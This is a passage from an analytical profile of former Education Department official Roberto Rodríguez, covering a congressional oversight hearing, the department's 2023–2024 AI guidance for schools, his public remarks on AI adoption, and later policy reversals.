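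He told the members that the department had turned over 1,335 pages in two batches and had offered to let committee staff view some of the redacted passages in person. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, then handed him a list of the 26 documents that the committee most wanted to see unredacted. The department had offered to show two of them, and Moran asked why it was withholding the rest.

Rodríguez said in general terms that the passages might reveal internal deliberations, confidential legal advice or personal information. He had read the pages, some of them uncensored, but couldn't say which of these reasons applied to any document on the list or name an official who could. He also couldn't state the legal test for protecting deliberations. Moran then explained that a document must come before a decision and form part of the reasoning toward it. Moran added that the department had never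 formally claimed that protection in writing. Rodríguez promised to take the questions back to the department.

Democrats called the hearing a waste of time. Glenn Ivey of Maryland argued that a court would have told the two sides to have their staffs settle the matter, and Eric Swalwell of California got Rodríguez to confirm that other committees had jurisdiction over his department. Ben Cline of Virginia, the subcommittee's chairman, gave the Republican position when he told the witnesses that "the more we get, the less likely you are coming back."

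More than 1,300 pages in seven weeks is hard to call defiance, and a subpoena one day after a cooperative letter was abrupt. But Moran's question was fair, because Congress cannot judge whether a deletion is proper if nobody will explain it. Rodríguez was standing in for a colleague, which explains some of the vagueness, though he said he had spent hours preparing.

Rodríguez told the subcommittee that he had spent eight years "leading the Democratic staff" of the HELP Committee, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on Compliance with Committee Oversight* (2023). That goes well beyond the title of "education counsel" he had used in speaking to the Senate two years earlier, and he had started on the committee's staff under Petroshius.

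### After the department

Rodríguez left office in January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to the presidency with a plan to close the Education Department. That May, Education Week invited him to discuss the department's future on video with Jim Blew, who had held the same post in Trump's first term. Blew had earlier led the Alliance for School Choice, which campaigned for public money to help families pay for private schools.

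They talked for more than an hour about teachers, returning power to the states, education research, civil rights and AI. Borowski and Rich noted in *Two Former Trump and Biden Appointees Hash Out What's Ahead* (2025) that the two respected each other and agreed on a surprising amount. Each man emailed a final argument before the video appeared in August.

Blew pointed to a new federal tax credit, the first of its kind, for donations that pay for private school tuition and other services, and to $60 million in added grants for charter schools. He called both "student-centric" and part of a welcome move away from "a large, dominant federal agency." His examples fit the first description better than the second, because the tax credit gives the federal government a new role in private schooling and the department itself awards the charter grants.

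In response, Rodríguez cited the administration's freeze on nearly $7 billion in education funds, which lasted for most of July, and the Senate appropriations committee's bipartisan vote to reject the administration's proposed cuts to the department and its grants. He also accused the administration of using civil rights laws that had protected students' access to education against efforts at inclusion.

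The freeze is his best evidence because it held up a sum equal to almost 9% of the department's annual budget just as districts were preparing for a new school year. The committee vote showed that some Republican senators also wanted to keep the department's programs, though such a vote is only an early step toward a budget.

In spring 2026 Rodríguez became a visiting fellow at Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy, through a program funded by the Doris Duke Foundation. Fellows can lecture, lead informal discussions and do research. His biography in the school's *Education and Child Well-Being Policy Leaders Join McCourt* credits him with leading the Education Department's work on pandemic recovery, the teaching workforce, high school redesign and college access, but names no specific programs or results in any of these areas.

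The policy office he ran has lost much of its standing in the department. In March 2025 the administration announced that it would cut nearly half the department's staff, and it closed the technology office. On October 7, 2025, the Senate confirmed four assistant secretaries, for civil rights, schools, colleges and congressional affairs, according to the U.S. Department of Education. None was for the policy office.

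Lindsey Burke had meanwhile become deputy chief of staff for policy and programs. She had written the education chapter of Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's second term. Her job title suggests that the secretary's staff took over at least some of the policy office's advisory work. In *An Architect of the Ed. Dept.'s Dismantling Will Leave the Agency*, Klein (2026) reported on November 17 that Burke would leave at the end of the month. It is unclear who will make policy after her, or how much of Rodríguez's old office is left to help.

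## The department's AI guidance and his statements on AI

The technology office published three documents on AI while Rodríguez supervised it: a report in May 2023, a guide for software developers in July 2024 and a toolkit for school leaders in October 2024. All three are guidance that districts were not required to follow.

### How the department made the 2023 report

The U.S. Department of Education's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Teaching and Learning* (2023) grew out of four listening sessions in June and August 2022. The department counted 1,075 registrants and about 700 attendees. The panelists and hosts included the computer scientists Hal Abelson and Peter Norvig.

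The last session took place about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the participants were not reacting to it. The department later took chatbots into account, but chose not to focus the report on any one product because the products change so fast.

In the acknowledgements, the department credits the "leadership and guidance" of Rodríguez, Kristina Ishmael and Bernadette Adams, a senior policy adviser in the technology office. This credit doesn't show who wrote which parts. The nonprofit Digital Promise supported the work with a team of eight under Jeremy Roschelle, a learning scientist whose research is cited in the footnotes. That team may well have drafted much of the text.

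### What the department meant by AI

The department defined AI as "automation based on associations." Ordinary school software stores a student's quiz scores and a library of lessons, while AI software looks for patterns in the scores and can pick the next lesson itself. The definition covers chatbots, tutoring programs, essay scoring, software that ranks job applicants and cameras used to detect cheating in exams.

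Each of these tools depends on a model, a mathematical description of the world that always leaves something out. The department gave the example of three students who make the same math mistake. One has trouble seeing, another has misunderstood the concept, and the third is upset about something that just happened on the playground. A teacher who knows them would respond to each differently, while software that detects only the wrong answer may treat them alike.

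Small errors of this kind can add up. The department described software that widens the gap between students by speeding up some and slowing down others on the basis of incomplete data, poor theories or biased assumptions. Suppose a program moves one student 10% faster than normal and another 10% slower. Over a 180-day school year, the first covers 198 days' worth of material and the second 162, a difference of about seven school weeks. If the second student's early scores were low only because of an illness, the program created most of this gap, even though it looks like a difference between the students.

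The department offered this as a simple illustration and did not cite a school where it had happened. Its other examples were closer to problems people had already noticed, such as voice recognition that handles regional dialects badly.

### Humans in the loop

The department's first recommendation was to keep humans in the loop, meaning that teachers and other people use their own judgment and make the final decision when an AI system recommends or automates something. It wanted AI in schools to be "more like an electric bike and less like robot vacuums," making work easier for people who stay in control rather than running unattended.

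The department wanted teachers to be involved in the use of chatbots at three points, or "loops." They would show students how to use a chatbot safely, watch how they used it and step in when something went wrong. When they planned lessons with one, they would check its suggestions for flaws and compare notes with colleagues. They would also help design and test such tools before any class used them. The department also wanted parents, students and school officials to look for the loops they were responsible for.

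For any of this to work, teachers must be able to see what the software is doing, so the department asked for AI that people could inspect and override, and that could explain its recommendations. In the invented case above, the teacher would need to know that the program had slowed the second student down, and why, and be able to reverse it.

A program that adjusts every problem for each of 25 students makes far more decisions than their teacher has time to review, and the more work it saves, the less control the teacher has. The department warned of a "human tendency to overly trust AI systems," which could leave a teacher approving whatever appears on the screen. Testing tools before they reach the classroom catches some errors without adding to the teacher's daily work. But the department did not settle which decisions a teacher must check, and in practice that determines whether the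 teacher stays in control.

### The seven recommendations

In brief, the department called on people throughout education to:

1. Keep humans in the loop.
2. Choose AI that fits a shared vision for education, starting from students' needs and not from what the technology can do.
3. Design it on modern principles of learning, so that it builds on students' strengths and supports group work, students with disabilities and English learners.
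4. Build trust, which past privacy violations and unproven products had damaged.
5. Inform educators and involve them in designing, testing and choosing the tools.
6. Direct research toward context: for whom a tool works, and under what conditions.
7. Develop guidelines and guardrails specific to education.

The last of these had the most potential force, since the rest depended on persuasion. The U.S. Department of Education's *Handout*, a short summary of the report, gave voluntary disclosures and purchasing checklists as examples of guidelines, and stronger regulations as an example of guardrails. The department said that FERPA and other privacy laws deserved review and that it would consider specific policies and regulations of its own.

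The department also wanted AI products to meet the standards of evidence in the Every Student Succeeds Act, which sorts research on a program's effectiveness into four levels. It wanted the people most affected by an AI tool to help develop it, "even if this slows the pace of adoption." Rodríguez himself, however, also warned about moving too slowly.

### The guide and the toolkit

In its two 2024 documents, the department applied these ideas to specific audiences. The July guide, *Designing for Education with Artificial Intelligence*, was for the companies that make the software. The department asked them to design products with educators, show evidence that the products help, protect students' civil rights and data, and be open about how the products work. In its 2023 report, it had asked schools to distrust broad claims about AI, and evidence from the companies would give schools a better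 basis for judging products.

The October toolkit, *Empowering Education Leaders*, was for the people who run schools and districts. It covered privacy and civil rights law, planning a strategy for AI, and choosing and evaluating tools. It was also a response to an October 2023 order from President Biden, which gave the department a year to produce policies and guidance on AI.

In 2024, the technology office also worked with the department's civil rights office on separate guidance about how civil rights law applies to AI tools in schools. Anil Hurkadli, who then ran the technology office, told K-12 Dive that without a clear account of the law, states and districts could easily buy products that violated it.

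### What Rodríguez said about AI

Rodríguez spoke about the report when the department released it in May 2023. "I am worried that we are not moving quickly enough," he told Klein (2023), in *Teachers Must Be Central to Unlocking How AI Can Improve Learning*. He was talking about school and district policies, which he wanted to capture AI's potential and minimize its risks, so a district could have addressed his concern by writing good rules, without buying anything.

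He went further on November 14, 2023, at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. Some educators had told him that they felt unprepared for AI and would wait to see what came next. He replied that "this is not one of those that you sit out," according to *Schools ‘Can’t Sit Out’ AI, Top U.S. Education Department Official Argues* (Klein, 2023). He said that students were already living with AI and that a school that avoided it would put them at a disadvantage and "create greater inequities."

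Rodríguez was enthusiastic about AI's potential to speed up progress in English, math and science, provide more individual instruction, and help students plan for college and careers. But he said schools needed privacy safeguards, teachers had to be the key decision-makers, and developers had to work with educators if they wanted products that worked in classrooms. He said the department was not looking for a single policy to suit everyone.

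Rodríguez was more specific about privacy. Asked about FERPA, he agreed that the 1974 law needed updating. He said students and teachers used an average of 148 technology tools a year, and many of the tools gathered student data. AI tools add to the problem because they require detailed information about how students work, well beyond class lists and grades. Only Congress could rewrite the law, but Rodríguez said the department had begun listening sessions on revising its regulations. His office administered FERPA, so he had more direct authority over student privacy than over anything else he discussed about AI.

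In September 2024 he joined a panel at the Harvard Graduate School of Education with Marta McAlister of Google for Education and Ying Xu, who studies how children learn from talking with AI. The Harvard Crimson reported that he presented AI as a support for teachers, not a replacement. "We want to align AI models to a shared vision of education," he said, repeating the report's second recommendation almost word for word. According to the Crimson, McAlister listed cheating, inaccuracy, bias and a decline in critical thinking among the concerns about AI.

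On these occasions, Rodríguez himself warned of risks to students' privacy, to teachers' control over instruction, and to children whose schools fell behind. He also warned, less directly, of products that don't help anyone learn.

### Was he right to hurry schools?

There is good evidence that schools needed AI policies sooner than they wrote them, because many students were using AI for schoolwork before their districts had told them or their teachers what was allowed. Martin West, the academic dean who moderated the Harvard panel, said that 72% of K–12 students reported having used AI for schoolwork as of May 2024. Keith Krueger, chief executive of the Consortium for School Networking, told K-12 Dive that 40% of districts in a 2024 survey had not released their own AI policy.

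It is harder to show that students lost anything when their schools held back on AI. In November 2026, Education Week described a Stanford review of the research in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple*. The review found some uses of AI more promising than others, but had caveats about almost all of them. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

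That result favors the kind of AI the department preferred. In 2023 the department pointed to intelligent tutoring systems, an older technology that comments on each step of a student's solution, and cited research that found them effective. The result gives much less support for adopting AI quickly. No one can show that students lost much learning if their district kept AI from them for these three years. But Rodríguez also argued that students needed to be prepared for a world full of AI, and studies of math or science learning don't test that.

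Rodríguez's warning about inequity has come partly true. In *What Happens When AI Outruns Title I Schools?*, Gonzalez, who teaches in a Title I school, worries that such schools are being left behind. He quotes University of Chicago researchers who found that schools with more disadvantaged students tend to have integrated AI less. This is only an association, though. The gap also does harm only if AI helps students in the better-off schools, and it may not help them much if a lot of its use there is writing their essays for them.

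Some large districts have since moved the other way. In September 2026 New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). Parents in New York had been pressing for limits. One of them, Kelly Clancy, had learned from her fourth grader that AI-powered reading assessments were replacing physical books, and she likened the lack of guardrails to "the Wild West," according to Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*.

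A district that adopts a ban after studying the matter has set a policy rather than avoided the issue, but Rodríguez could fairly reply that a ban controls only what happens at school. Children can still use a chatbot at home, where no teacher is involved, and a school that never discusses AI gives up its chance to teach them to use it well. He could add that Clancy's complaint describes what happens when districts buy software without the safeguards Rodríguez asked for.

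Those safeguards, however, were voluntary. Rodríguez urged schools to engage with AI when the department could only advise them on how to do it safely, and when hardly anyone knew which uses helped. In his 2023 remarks to Klein and at the think tank, he also didn't distinguish between young children and teenagers, a distinction New York later made. His case for writing rules early and teaching older students about AI is strong, but the evidence still doesn't support giving it to nine-year-olds.

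### After January 2025

On March 12, 2025, soon after the change of administration, the technology office's seven employees received an email that "abolished" their positions. Langreo and Prothero (2025) noted in *The Ed. Dept. Axed Its Office of Ed Tech* that the office had been responsible for the national education technology plan and for helping states and districts use technology. Krueger told K-12 Dive that Congress had created the office by law in 1994, and that he expected the courts to find that leaving it unstaffed was unlawful.

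When the office closed, its publications went offline, including the three on AI. The European Edtech Alliance, a nonprofit, put copies on its own website, and in April 2025 the think tank New America published *An Archive of Former Office of Education Technology (OET) Resources*. Schools can still read the documents, but the office can no longer update them.

The new administration continued to support AI in schools. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order promoting AI education, and on July 22 the department told schools and colleges how they could spend federal grants on AI. Campus Technology's *ED Issues Guidance on the Use of Federal Grant Funds* (2025) listed three main uses: instructional materials, tutoring, and advice on colleges and careers. Rodríguez had named much the same uses at the American Enterprise Institute. According to the U.S. Department of Education's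 announcement, Education Secretary Linda McMahon also stressed the role of parents and teachers in guiding the ethical use of AI. At the same time, she proposed making AI a priority in future grant competitions, which would put federal money behind the department's encouragement.

By 2026 the administration was less united on technology in schools. On August 20 Kirsten Baesler, the assistant secretary for elementary and secondary education, sent out a letter on the educational value of technology, which THE Journal covered in *Department of Education Issues New Guidance on Education Technology and Screen Time* (2026). In October, Barnum (2026) reported in *Inside a Trump official's private and provocative meeting with ed-tech supporters* that some officials were still promoting AI in schools while others warned about harmful screen time. Arielle Roth, who was leading the federal effort to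 cut screen time in schools, had compared supporters of education technology to the tobacco industry, according to two people at the meeting.

On December 3, 2026, the department rescinded 118 guidance documents from several administrations, the oldest from 1979. McMahon wrote that the department would no longer rely on them as statements of its "current interpretation, policy, or enforcement position" (Knott, 2026, *ED Rescinds “Outdated” Guidance Docs*). The department said it wanted to curb "federal micromanagement," but one expert expected confusion in schools (Modan, 2026, *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents*).

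*Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026) reports that one of the 118 was a Biden-era document about AI bias. That description fits the 2024 civil rights guidance better than the technology office's three documents, though the 2023 report also dealt with bias. The civil rights laws have not changed, so a district that buys a biased AI product can still break them.
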